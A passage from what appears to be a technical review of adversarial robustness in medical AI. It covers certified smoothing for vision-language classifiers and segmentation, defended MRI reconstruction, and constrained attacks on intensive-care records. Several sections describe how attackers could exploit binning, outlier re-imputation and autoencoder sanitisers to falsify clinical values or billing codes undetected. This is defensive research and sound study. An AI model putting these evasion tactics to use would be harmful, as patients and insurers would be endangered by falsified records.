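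These models lose accuracy quickly under Gaussian noise, which makes them poor base classifiers for smoothing. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual remedies are often impractical in medicine. Retraining on noisy images takes a lot of computing power and access to large collections of private patient data. A custom denoiser must be trained separately for each noise level, and a diffusion model needs many medical training images.

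PromptSmooth leaves both encoders unchanged. It replaces the words around the name of the diagnosis with lists of numbers, called learned prompts, and adjusts only those. In the few-shot version, the developer takes 16 labelled images per class, adds noise of several strengths and tunes the prompts $P$ to lower the ordinary classification loss:

$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_P(x_i+\eta),y_i\big)\Big].$$

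One set of prompts then works for every noise level. The zero-shot version needs no labels. When a patient's image arrives, the system makes 100 noisy copies, averages the model's class probabilities over them and takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one class, so the step pushes the copies towards the same confident answer. Both versions need the model's gradients, so a hospital that can only submit images to a finished product can't use them.

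Hussein and colleagues tested three models on six datasets. The table shows results for KatherColon, a set of colon tissue images with nine classes. They used 500 test images and 10,000 noisy copies of each. Random guessing would give about 11% accuracy.

| Certified accuracy on KatherColon, with clean accuracy in brackets | ℓ2 radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
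| Handwritten prompts | 49.4% (56.6%) | 20.8% (28.9%) | 11.0% (11.0%) | 11.0% (11.0%) |
| Custom denoiser | 48.2% (55.0%) | 31.0% (45.2%) | 17.4% (26.2%) | 14.6% (26.2%) |
| Diffusion denoiser | 57.0% (58.0%) | 41.0% (53.0%) | 26.0% (53.0%) | 16.0% (53.0%) |
| Few-shot prompts | 78.2% (81.2%) | 52.2% (75.6%) | 26.4% (50.4%) | 17.6% (50.4%) |
| Zero-shot prompts | 53.4% (57.6%) | 29.0% (30.2%) | 28.6% (30.2%) | 27.4% (30.2%) |
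| Few-shot and zero-shot combined | 81.8% (82.0%) | 74.8% (76.6%) | 48.4% (54.0%) | 45.6% (54.0%) |

Few-shot prompts needed 144 labelled images and 40 seconds of training, and did much better than either denoiser at small radii. From a radius of 1.0 onwards, they were about level with the diffusion denoiser. The combined version appears far better still, and Hussein and colleagues emphasise its 29.6-point lead over the diffusion denoiser at a radius of 1.5. It certifies an image in 1.9 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 40 seconds for the diffusion denoiser.

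### A certificate for a model that changes with the image

The combined version's larger radii depend on tuning the prompts to the test image. The smoothing theorem doesn't allow for this step because it applies only when the same base classifier votes on both the original and the altered image. Suppose the system receives a clean scan $x$, tunes its prompts to $P(x)$ and certifies a radius of 1.5. If an attacker had altered the scan to $x+\delta$, the system would have tuned its prompts to $P(x+\delta)$ and voted with a different classifier. The certificate covers only the classifier with prompts $P(x)$, which the system would not have used on the altered scan.

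The tuning also explains why certified accuracy barely falls as the radius grows. With zero-shot prompts, certified accuracy is 29.0% at a radius of 0.5 and still 27.4% at 1.5, because the tuning has just trained the system to classify the noisy copies alike. This agreement is weaker evidence of robustness than agreement among copies that a fixed model classifies independently.

The practical risk may be small, because one gradient step averaged over 100 noisy copies probably changes little when the image changes slightly, but that would need a proof. A sound alternative would tune the prompts on each noisy copy before classifying it. Tuning and classification would then form one fixed function, though this would require a gradient step for every vote. Until someone does this, only the few-shot figures are fully certified.

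The chest X-ray results are weak with or without zero-shot tuning. At a radius of 0.5, few-shot prompts alone certified 47.6% of images in a two-class COVID-19 task and 27.0% in a three-class pneumonia task. Combining them with zero-shot tuning raised these figures to 52.8% and 33.4%. If the classes were equally common, a model that always gave the same answer would have a certified accuracy of about 50% and 33%.

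Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, introduce PromptSmooth++, a successor to PromptSmooth. They write that the original did not address the image side of the model and performed poorly under strong noise. Their few-shot version jointly learns prompts for both encoders. Their zero-shot version tunes low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the image encoder's weights, on noisy copies of the test image. They report significantly higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on several models and types of scan. The few-shot version is safer to rely on, because the zero-shot adapters make the model depend on the image being certified.

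For models that write an answer instead of choosing a label, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) first sorts the generated answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, then takes the vote over those classes. The same approach could certify whether a generated radiology report mentions a collapsed lung, but the rest of the report's wording would remain uncertified.

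### Voting on every pixel

To smooth a segmentation model, the defender runs it on many noisy copies of the image and counts the votes separately at each pixel. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, identified two obstacles to certifying the result. A certificate for the whole mask can be no larger than the radius of its weakest pixel, so a single pixel on the edge of the heart, where the vote is nearly even, would reduce it to almost nothing. Errors also add up across pixels. A 512 × 512 X-ray has 262,144 pixels, so if each pixel's test has a 0.1% chance of error, about 262 of them could get false certificates.

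Fischer and colleagues' method, SegCertify, lets the model abstain on the weak pixels. As *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains, a pixel gets no label if its top class has a probability below a threshold $\tau$. All the pixels that do get a label then share the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With $\tau=0.75$, the radius is about $0.67\sigma$, whether a pixel's vote was unanimous or only just good enough.

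SegCertify limits the chance of even one false certificate in an image to at most $\alpha$. For each pixel, it computes a p-value, the probability of a vote at least this one-sided if the class's true probability were no higher than $\tau$. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the $N$ p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$ and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and the model abstains on that pixel and all those after it.

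This makes the test much stricter. With 100 noisy copies, $\tau=0.75$ and $\alpha=0.001$, a pixel tested alone would need 89 votes. In a 512 × 512 image, the first pixels in the sorted list need 97, and even after 90% of the pixels have passed, the next one needs 96. A pixel whose top class has a 90% chance of winning each noisy copy gets at least 96 votes only about 2% of the time, so the model will usually abstain on it. More noisy copies would recover many such pixels.

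The certificate covers all the labelled pixels together, so no perturbation with norm below $R$ can change any of their labels. It therefore also bounds measurements taken from the mask. If 20,000 pixels have a certified heart label and the model abstains on 3,000, the heart's measured area must stay between 20,000 and 23,000 pixels under any attack within the radius. A cardiologist checking for an enlarged heart may find that range more useful than the mask.

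### Certified masks with and without a diffusion denoiser

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied the per-pixel vote to chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. They placed a diffusion denoiser in front of an ordinary segmentation model and removed the noise in a single step, as Carlini and colleagues did for classification. They used an existing denoiser trained on everyday photographs. It still outperformed denoisers they had trained on X-rays, which weakens the claim that diffusion denoisers need large medical datasets.

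They compared this with SegCertify, which has no denoiser and relies on a model trained on noisy images. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They used 100 noisy copies per image, with $\tau=0.75$ and $\alpha=0.001$.

| Certified Dice with ResUNet++: SegCertify / diffusion denoiser | σ = 0.25, radius 0.17 | σ = 0.50, radius 0.34 | σ = 1.00, radius 0.67 |
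|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.07 / 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.02 / 0.87 |
| Clavicles | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 0.28 |
| Skin lesions | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.41 / 0.83 | 0.00 / 0.77 |
| Colonoscopy | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.00 / 0.26 |

The denoiser's advantage at the two higher noise levels is partly due to the set-up, because Laousy and colleagues trained the SegCertify models only on noise with $\sigma=0.25$ but also tested them at 0.50 and 1.00. Cohen and colleagues train a separate model for each noise level, and a SegCertify model trained at 1.00 would probably not have dropped to zero. At 0.25, where training and testing match, SegCertify was slightly better on lungs and clearly better on clavicles, while the denoiser was better on skin lesions and colonoscopies.

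The denoiser has a practical advantage because the hospital can keep a segmentation model trained on clean images. On untouched X-rays, that model had Dice scores of 0.97 for lungs and 0.93 for clavicles, compared with 0.91 and 0.84 for the version trained on noisy images.

As noise increased, certified Dice fell much more for small structures than for large organs. With the denoiser, it fell from 0.95 to 0.90 for the lungs between the lowest and highest noise levels, and from 0.78 to 0.28 for the clavicles. Laousy and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the clavicles' small size and note that denoising may lose fine detail. The drop also depended on the model. On a second lung dataset, ResUNet++ still scored 0.90 at the highest noise level, while DeepLabV2 fell from 0.80 to 0.04.

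The scores may overstate the method's performance, because Laousy and colleagues ignore the abstain class when they calculate Dice. Suppose a clavicle covers 1,000 pixels, of which the model labels 600 correctly, mislabels 100 as background and abstains on 300. Leaving out the 300 gives a Dice score of 0.92, while counting them as missed gives 0.75. Ignoring abstentions could also explain why SegCertify's certified Dice for lungs at $\sigma=0.25$ was 0.96, higher than the 0.91 that the same kind of noise-trained model achieved on clean images without abstaining.

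Abstention rates on this dataset ranged from 5% to 12% of all pixels with the denoiser. A low overall rate can still include frequent abstention around the clavicles, because they occupy a small part of an X-ray. Laousy and colleagues saw the uncertain areas around them grow as the noise increased. A radiologist would learn much more from a separate abstention rate for each structure.

### Comparing the radii with real changes to a scan

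The largest radius that Hussein and colleagues report in PromptSmooth is 1.5, for images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly, alters each number by $1.5/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.0039. An 8-bit file cannot record a change smaller than one grey level, and this is 0.99 of one. Laousy and colleagues' largest radius, 0.67 on a 512 × 512 greyscale X-ray, allows a change of a third of a grey level per pixel if intensities run from 0 to 1.

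The same radius allows larger pixel changes when they are confined to a small area. On that X-ray, a radius of 0.67 covers any change of up to 17 grey levels within a 10 × 10 square, which could include a faint spot that an attacker adds to or removes from the lung. Such a certificate is useful for organ outlines, because a spot in the lung shouldn't move the edge of the heart. For a tumour classifier, a radius large enough to cover a whole faint tumour would suggest a mistake, as with the microcalcifications.

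Common changes that affect the whole scan fall outside the radius. A small difference in exposure could easily brighten every pixel of the X-ray by one grey level, three times what the radius allows. MBZUAI's *When medical AI meets messy reality* (2025), an article from the university where PromptSmooth was developed, quotes a researcher's warning that slight patient movement can make a model read a diseased retina as normal. Suppose movement blurs a 224 × 224 colour image sideways, averaging each pixel with its neighbour. A retinal photograph has many edges, and one vertical edge running the height of the image, with a contrast of 40 grey levels, would alone give the change a length of 2.0.

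Such changes degrade model performance even without an attacker. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), by Imam, Marew and Yaqub, introduces a benchmark of image corruptions. Leading medical vision-language models perform badly on it, according to MBZUAI's article. Their remedy, RobustMedCLIP, is an empirical defence with no certified radius.

The conference accepted Hussein and colleagues' paper, but a senior reviewer recommended rejecting it and asked why anyone should assume that attackers limit themselves to the ℓ2 norm. Hussein and colleagues had replied to similar questions that their certificate protects against any norm-based attack. The reviewer's objection is a good one, because the certificate covers only attacks that stay within the certified ℓ2 radius, and an ℓ∞ attack with the common budget of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 12 on their images.

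*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a way to certify robustness to changes in shape, size and style instead of changes to pixels. Text prompts define each change, and a number sets its extent. These certificates would be closer to what clinicians care about, but they depend on the model connecting the words with the right visual change. There is no evidence yet on how the method performs on scans.

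### Smoothing inside an MRI reconstruction

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, known as k-space data, and software converts them into an image. To shorten the scan, the scanner may record only a quarter of the frequencies, and a neural network helps fill in the rest. An attacker perturbs the recorded data $y$ to make the reconstructed image as wrong as possible. Since few people can access the raw data, this worst-case test is also useful for checking how the network handles unlucky noise.

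Averaging reconstructions over noisy copies of $y$ gives a much weaker guarantee than a vote. Suppose each pixel of the reconstruction lies between 0 and 1, and $g(y)$ is one pixel's average over the noise. The argument behind the classification theorem then gives

$$g(y+\delta)\le\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(g(y)\big)+\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

A perturbation of length $0.1\sigma$ can raise a mid-grey pixel by up to 10 grey levels, and one of length $\sigma$ by up to 87. An average starts to change under even a small perturbation, whereas a majority label stays fixed until the vote crosses one half. Averaging also blurs the image, so a small lesion that appears in half of the noisy reconstructions has half its contrast in the result.

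In practice, smoothing the whole reconstruction doesn't work well, according to Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *SMUG*. They studied MoDL, a method that alternates between two steps. A network $D$ denoises the current image to give $z$, and a data-consistency step then reconciles $z$ with the scanner's measurements. For a scanner with a single receiving coil, the second step treats each frequency $k$ separately:

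$$x_k=\frac{y_k+\lambda z_k}{1+\lambda}\ \text{ if the scanner recorded } k,\qquad x_k=z_k\ \text{ if it did not.}$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how far the network's output can override the measurements. When the scanner records a quarter of the frequencies, the network alone supplies the other three quarters, so a small perturbation can cause a large error.

If the defender adds noise to $y$, the data-consistency step puts that noise back into the image at every round. SMUG, short for smoothed unrolling, leaves $y$ alone and adds noise only to the image that enters the network. It replaces $D(x)$ with the average

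$$z=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[D(x+\eta)\big]$$

in each round. The developer first trains $D$ to remove noise from clean images. Further training then rewards accurate reconstructions and denoised outputs that stay stable when noise is added.

*Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the longer version of the work, moves the attack from the image to the k-space data. It also lets the system learn weights for the average, which improves image quality. Liang and colleagues report better robustness than adversarial training, smoothing of the whole reconstruction and a leading diffusion method. Even without an attack, an undefended MoDL network trained on a quarter of the frequencies produced a worse image when it received half of them or ran for 16 rounds instead of 8. SMUG reduced both problems.

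SMUG has measured gains, and Liang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, its reconstruction stays stable when the measurements change and when the number of rounds grows. This doesn't certify that a diagnosis will stay the same, because a reconstruction can be close to the original overall and still lose a lesion a few pixels wide.

### Purifying an MRI scan

Alkhouri, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification*, put a diffusion purifier in front of MoDL. The purifier works like DiffPure and starts from the rough image computed from the measurements, but after each denoising step it makes the image agree with the measurements again. They also fine-tune MoDL on purified images.

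Purification works differently here than in classification because it repeatedly returns to the measurements. In the single-coil case, each return resets every recorded frequency to the value the scanner supplied, including the attacker's change, so the purifier can't remove the perturbation from the recorded data. It can only keep the perturbation from distorting the frequencies that the scanner didn't record. That may be enough, since most of the damage comes from a network amplifying a tiny change.

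Alkhouri and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and perturbed images move closer together as the purifier adds noise. The result resembles Nie and colleagues' theorem for DiffPure and has the same limitations, so it gives no certified radius for an individual scan.

The evidence for the protection itself is experimental. Alkhouri and colleagues report much better results than adversarial training and smoothing of the whole reconstruction, and a purifier trained on knee scans also helped with brain scans. Their earlier version tested only attacks computed against MoDL, but the attack in this one takes account of both MoDL and the purifier. This makes the evidence stronger than most of the results for medical classifiers, although the gradient problems that inflated DiffPure's first scores could still affect these results.

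Diffusion models can also be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) tested diffusion models that reconstruct the image themselves, using perturbations computed against other networks. A transferred perturbation with a budget of only 0.01 distorted the shape of the brain's grey matter in the reconstruction. The attack did not use the diffusion model's weights, so an attacker with them could probably do more damage.

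## Small changes to clinical records and how to sanitise them

A scan consists of thousands of numbers of the same kind, so it makes sense to set the same limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel. A patient record mixes different kinds of values, such as age, sex, a diagnosis code and creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function). Adding 4 to every entry would make the patient four years older, barely change a creatinine level measured in µmol/L, and could produce sex and diagnosis codes that don't exist.

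Imperceptibility doesn't help to define a small change in tabular data, because anyone reading the table can see the values. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) give the example of a fraud detector that receives a payment's amount and source device. They ask whether changing the amount from $200 to $201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. They also doubt that imperceptibility matters, since a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector has succeeded even if the change is noticeable.

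Even a large false entry in a clinical record is a successful attack if nobody notices it, because the entry doesn't change the patient's illness. A perturbation of a scan, by contrast, has to be small partly so that the scan still shows the same disease.

### Feasibility constraints

A feasibility constraint is a rule that a realistic record must obey. Some rules concern a field's type, so the number of previous admissions must be a whole number and the diagnosis must be an existing code. Others set a range, such as 0 to 120 for age. Rules can also relate one field to another, so systolic blood pressure must exceed diastolic, and a day's lowest heart rate can't be above its highest.

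An attacker also can't change every field. A patient can lie about smoking but can't alter a test result that the laboratory's analyser sends straight to the record. Which fields an attacker can change depends on who they are, so the defender needs separate lists for a patient, a billing clerk and an intruder in the hospital network.

An ordinary gradient attack ignores these constraints. One step of PGD may give the patient 2.3 admissions or a diastolic pressure above the systolic, and a system that rejects impossible records would stop it. The model would then look robust, although an attack that obeyed the constraints might succeed. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that, among models with ordinary training, accuracy against attacks that ignored the constraints had no relation to accuracy against attacks that obeyed them.

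### Three ways to measure a change

Scaled distance is the closest equivalent to an image budget. The evaluator rescales each field so that its lowest value in the data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then measures the change with a norm. If creatinine runs from 40 to 1,040 µmol/L, a rise from 90 to 190 has a size of 0.10. A single mistyped value of 10,040 would make the range ten times wider and reduce the size of the same rise to 0.01.

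Categorical data fits this scheme badly. Developers usually give each diagnosis code its own column, containing 1 if the patient has that code and 0 otherwise. Replacing one code with another changes two columns by 1, so the change always has an ℓ2 size of √2 (about 1.41), whether the codes describe nearly the same condition or unrelated ones.

Counting the changed fields avoids the problem of units but ignores how far each field moves. A third option is the cost to the attacker, which Kireev and his co-workers prefer. In Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, each category has a table of prices for changing it into every other category. Impossible changes have an infinite price, and a change may cost more in one direction than in the other. The total must stay within the budget:

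$$c(x,x')=\sum_i c_i(x_i,x'_i)\le\varepsilon .$$

| Change to a record | Scaled ℓ2 distance | Fields changed | Cost to a billing clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine up from 90 to 190 µmol/L | 0.10 | 1 | High, if the result comes straight from the laboratory |
| A related diagnosis code in place of the true one | 1.41 | 1 | Almost nothing |
| A shift of 1% of the range in each of ten vital signs | 0.03 | 10 | High, if bedside monitors supply the values |

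Measured by scaled distance, doubling a creatinine value, which can mean serious kidney injury, is one-fourteenth the size of swapping one code for a similar one. Only the cost column shows that the clerk would swap the code rather than change the creatinine value. Finlayson and colleagues described this attack as already common in medical billing.

An attack's cost can also be compared with its gain, which varies between attacks. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some minimum. If a false record costs $2,000 to arrange, an attacker would use it for a $5,000 claim but not for a $500 one. They found that a defence that treats all records as equally valuable can reduce robustness against an attacker who targets the valuable ones.

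A hospital doesn't know what an attack would cost the attacker. It only needs a lower bound on that cost, because a system that withstands a cheap attack also withstands the same attack when it costs more. But many reasons for altering a record, such as hiding a mistake, are hard to value in dollars.

### Attacks on health records

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a model that predicts whether a critically ill patient will die in hospital. They prepared 37,559 patient histories from MIMIC-III, a large public collection of intensive-care records, with 19 vital signs and laboratory results at each of 48 hourly steps. The model was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, and it had an AUC of 0.91.

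Their attack looks for an altered record $\tilde X$ that minimises

$$\max\{s_{\text{old}}(\tilde X)-s_{\text{new}}(\tilde X),\,0\}+\lambda\|\tilde X-X\|_1 .$$

$s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the model's raw scores for its original answer and for the one the attacker wants. The first term reaches zero once $s_{\text{new}}$ is as high as $s_{\text{old}}$. The second adds up the sizes of all the changes, which favours attacks that leave most entries unchanged.

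For more than half of the patients, the attack changed the prediction from survival to death by altering 3% of the entries, or about 27 of 912, each by no more than 0.15 of its range. The reverse change was harder. The attack mostly altered recent measurements. Across the whole group, the model was most sensitive to sodium and carbon dioxide in one direction and to creatinine and sodium in the other. Sun and colleagues did not strictly constrain the changes because they wanted to show clinicians where a measurement error would do the most harm.

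Other attacks change diagnosis codes and similar yes-or-no entries. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduces LAVA, which makes as few changes as possible by using the model's internal workings to find the visit and entry that matter most. *MedAttacker* (2021) needs only the model's outputs. It achieved 73% of LAVA's effect on heart-failure data and 81% on kidney-disease data, so keeping the model's weights secret gives limited protection. *SurvAttack* (2024) attacks models that predict survival time and chooses its changes using a medical ontology, a structured catalogue of related conditions.

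### Checks and repairs

The simplest sanitiser checks each record against the feasibility constraints. A range check catches an age of 430 but not a change from 43 to 34. Comparing the record with an independent copy, such as the national patient register, would catch both.

Consistency checks between fields can be much stronger. Three of the fields in Sun and colleagues' data are blood pH, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide, which obey a standard chemical equation:

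$$\text{pH}=6.1+\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{bicarbonate}}{0.03\times\text{carbon dioxide}}\right).$$

The Henderson-Hasselbalch equation gives a pH of 7.40 when bicarbonate is 24 mmol/L and carbon dioxide is 40 mmHg. If an attacker raises only the carbon dioxide, to 50 mmHg, the equation gives 7.30, and the recorded 7.40 looks suspicious. An attacker who knows about this check can lower the recorded pH to match, but that second change may move the prediction away from the result the attacker wants. The check would need some tolerance because staff may take the samples at different times.

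A system can also repair an impossible record by replacing it with the nearest feasible one. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 118 over 75 and the attacker changes the 75 to 125. The nearest record in which the diastolic pressure doesn't exceed the systolic has 121.5 for both. This repair keeps nearly all of the attacker's change and alters the systolic value, which was correct. Sending the record back for someone to check would be safer.

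Checking and repair have no effect on a false record that obeys every rule. Repair returns the nearest feasible record, which in this case is the original. Athalye and colleagues exploited the same weakness in image purifiers.

### Binning

Binning divides a field's range into intervals and replaces every value with the midpoint of its interval. Suppose a laboratory reports potassium in mmol/L and the system uses bins of 5.0–5.5 and 5.5–6.0, with midpoints of 5.25 and 5.75. If an attacker raises a value from 5.01 to 5.49, the model receives 5.25 in both cases, so the change of 0.48 has no effect. If the attacker raises a value from 5.49 to 5.51, the model receives 5.75 instead of 5.25, so binning turns a change of 0.02, smaller than most laboratories would report, into a change of 0.5.

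Binning, like rounding pixel values, removes changes within a bin and magnifies those that cross an edge. If potassium bins are 0.5 wide and starting values are evenly spread, an attacker who can raise potassium by up to 0.1 can move a fifth of those values into the next bin. If each of 19 fields independently has a one-in-five chance of lying that close to a useful boundary, nearly 99% of patients will have at least one field the attacker can push across. A single jump won't always change the prediction, but the attacker can look for patients and fields where it does.

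Wider bins leave fewer values near an edge, but they also hide real changes. A rise in creatinine of about 27 µmol/L within 48 hours is enough to diagnose acute kidney injury. With bins 50 µmol/L wide, a patient whose creatinine rose from 70 to 98 would stay in the 50–100 bin, and the model would receive the same input for both values.

Binning also removes the gradient, but attackers can work with an approximate one. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues bin numeric fields to treat every field as a category. During the attack, they let a field be a mixture, such as 70% one bin and 30% the next, which gives a usable gradient. After each step they return the record to valid mixtures within the cost budget. They developed this method for adversarial training, but an attacker could use it too, choosing a single bin for each field at the end. A search that tries one change after another took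 them between 1 and 10 seconds per record, which is too slow for training a model but fast enough for falsifying a single claim.

### Replacing suspect values

Re-imputation treats a suspicious value as missing and replaces it with an estimate. Sun and colleagues did this when preparing their data, though not as a defence. For each field, they discarded values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third, and substituted the patient's previous value.

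If the middle half of potassium readings lay between 3.7 and 4.5, this rule would keep values from 2.5 to 5.7. It would catch a crude attack that changed 4.2 to 9.0. But if the patient's potassium had actually risen from 4.2 to 6.8, which is a medical emergency, the system would replace the 6.8 with 4.2 and the model would never see the dangerous value. The rule treats a rare true value the same way as an error, just as a median filter can remove a microcalcification along with noise.

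An attacker who knows the rule can use it to make a worrying result look normal. Suppose the true potassium is 5.6 mmol/L and the previous value was 4.2. If the attacker raises the 5.6 to 5.8, just outside the limit, the system discards it and gives the model 4.2. The rule also doesn't catch smaller changes that keep the value inside the limits. With a range of 2.5 to 5.7, the largest change in Sun and colleagues' attack would be about 0.5 mmol/L.

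A more careful system would predict each field from the others and replace only values that are far from their predictions. This should help against an isolated change to a predictable field, such as carbon dioxide in the example above, but less when an attacker changes several related fields together, because the false values are then consistent with one another.

### Rebuilding the record with an autoencoder

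Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, adapted the image defence MagNet to sequences of health records. They trained an autoencoder on clean records from MIMIC-III, using a network that processes each sequence both forwards and backwards in time. Their system flags a record if it fails any of three tests:

- the reconstruction differs too much from the record
- the mortality model gives too different an answer for the reconstruction
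- the model is too unsure about the reconstruction, measured by entropy

The mortality model then receives the reconstruction of a flagged record instead of the original. If the hospital sets each test to pass 95% of clean records, up to 15% of clean records could fail at least one test and be rewritten. As with scans, rewriting may remove rare findings.

Wang and colleagues report that RADAR caught more than 90% of adversarial records and raised the mortality model's accuracy by more than 90%. They tested an attack much like Sun and colleagues' and an "enhanced" one that was meant to make false records look more like clean ones. The enhanced attack also tries to increase the quantity

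$$N(x\mid x_{\text{adv}},I)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\|x-x_{\text{adv}}\|_2^2\big).$$

This depends only on the distance between the patient's true record and the false one. It rewards smaller changes but doesn't account for what clean records generally look like. Neither attack's loss includes the autoencoder or any of the three tests, so we can infer little from the results about how RADAR would perform against an attacker who sets out to fool it. Such an attacker could add all three tests to the loss and follow gradients through the autoencoder, which is an ordinary neural network.

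*ROAST* (2026) trains anomaly detectors on attacked records from selected patients, for tasks that include predicting blood glucose and mortality. Its experiments test whether a selection guided by one attack algorithm still works for others. This helps show whether the detector has learned only patterns specific to one attack, but a new algorithm isn't necessarily designed to evade the detector.

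### Intensive-care models under a constrained attack

The best evidence on clinical tables comes from TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues' collection of over 200 tests of neural networks. One of its five datasets has 186 fields and 31 linear constraints, and covers 91,713 intensive-care patients. The task is to predict which patients died, and 8.6% did.

The attack, called CAA, has two stages. The first is a version of PGD that subtracts a penalty for every broken rule and repairs the record after each step:

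$$x^{t+1}=R_\Omega\Big(\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t+\eta_t\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\Big[\ell(h(x^t),y)-\sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x^t)\Big]\Big)\Big).$$

The operator $R_\Omega$ is a repair step like the one a defender might use. The second stage is a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. In each of 100 rounds, it makes many altered records, keeps the most promising and combines them. The ℓ2 norm of the total change was limited to 0.5. With fields scaled from 0 to 1, that allows a shift of half the range in one field, or about 4% of the range in each of the 186 fields at once.

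The table gives the share of deaths that the model predicted. The attacker tries to make the patients who died look likely to survive.

| Deaths correctly predicted | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, CAA | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 45.9% | 77.3% | 65.1% |
| RLN | 77.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 66.6% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 50.3% | 72.1% | 52.1% |
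| STG | 77.7% | 50.3% | 62.6% | 45.2% |
| TabNet | 79.8% | 5.3% | 98.4% | 58.4% |

TabNet was the best model on clean records and by far the worst under attack, so clean performance is a poor guide to robustness. Adversarial training helped four of the five models. However, these scores ignore false alarms, and a model that predicted death for everyone would get 100% in every column, which makes TabNet's 98.4% suspicious. On the benchmark's phishing data, adversarial training also raised TabNet's detection rate above 99%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 63%.

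One of the STG figures may be a mistake. When Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on the ordinarily trained models in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, STG scored 63.6% instead of 50.3%. The other four models stayed within half a percentage point of their earlier scores.

TabularBench counts any record that breaks a rule as a failed attack, so its scores include a perfect check of the 31 constraints against an attacker who knows every constraint. This is the closest thing to an adaptive test of a tabular sanitiser, and the scores of models with standard training still fell by 17 to 75 percentage points. More detailed rules, such as the equation for blood pH, might do better.

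### Models that learn from a table of examples

Developers train a tabular foundation model once, on large numbers of artificial tables, so a hospital doesn't need to train it on its own data. The hospital gives the model labelled patient records, called the context, and the new patient's record, and the model makes its prediction by comparing them. Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with up to 10,000 records as context. They used the same intensive-care data, constraints and budget, and gave the attacker full access to the model and its context.

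| Deaths correctly predicted | Clean | First stage of CAA only | Full CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, adversarial fine-tuning | 73.3% | 38.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFNv2, adversarial context | 70.7% | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL, adversarial fine-tuning | 71.6% | 44.1% | 32.2% |
| TabICL, adversarial context | 76.2% | 60.0% | 54.7% |
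| XGBoost | 80.4% | – | 35.7% |
| Random forest | 49.3% | – | 11.0% |

Fine-tuning the weights on attacked records gave almost no protection against the full attack. Adding attacked records with their correct labels to the context worked much better and didn't change the weights. It slightly increased false alarms in TabICL, where the share of death predictions that were correct fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. Even so, the adversarially trained RLN network from TabularBench did better than either foundation model. A longer genetic search lowered the undefended models' scores further.

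The attacker doesn't need the hospital's exact records. Djilani and colleagues built attacks on a copy of TabPFNv2 with only a tenth of the context, and these reduced the real system to 36.9%, compared with 30.8% when they had all of it. Attacks built on TabICL also reduced XGBoost from 80.4% to 56.7%.

The last two rows of the table give some indirect evidence about binning. XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees, which compare each field with a series of thresholds. Like a model behind a binning step, they ignore changes that don't cross a threshold and have no useful gradient, so the first stage of CAA doesn't work on them. The genetic search still defeated them in most cases, so a neural network behind a binning step would probably be vulnerable to it too.

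### The missing adaptive tests

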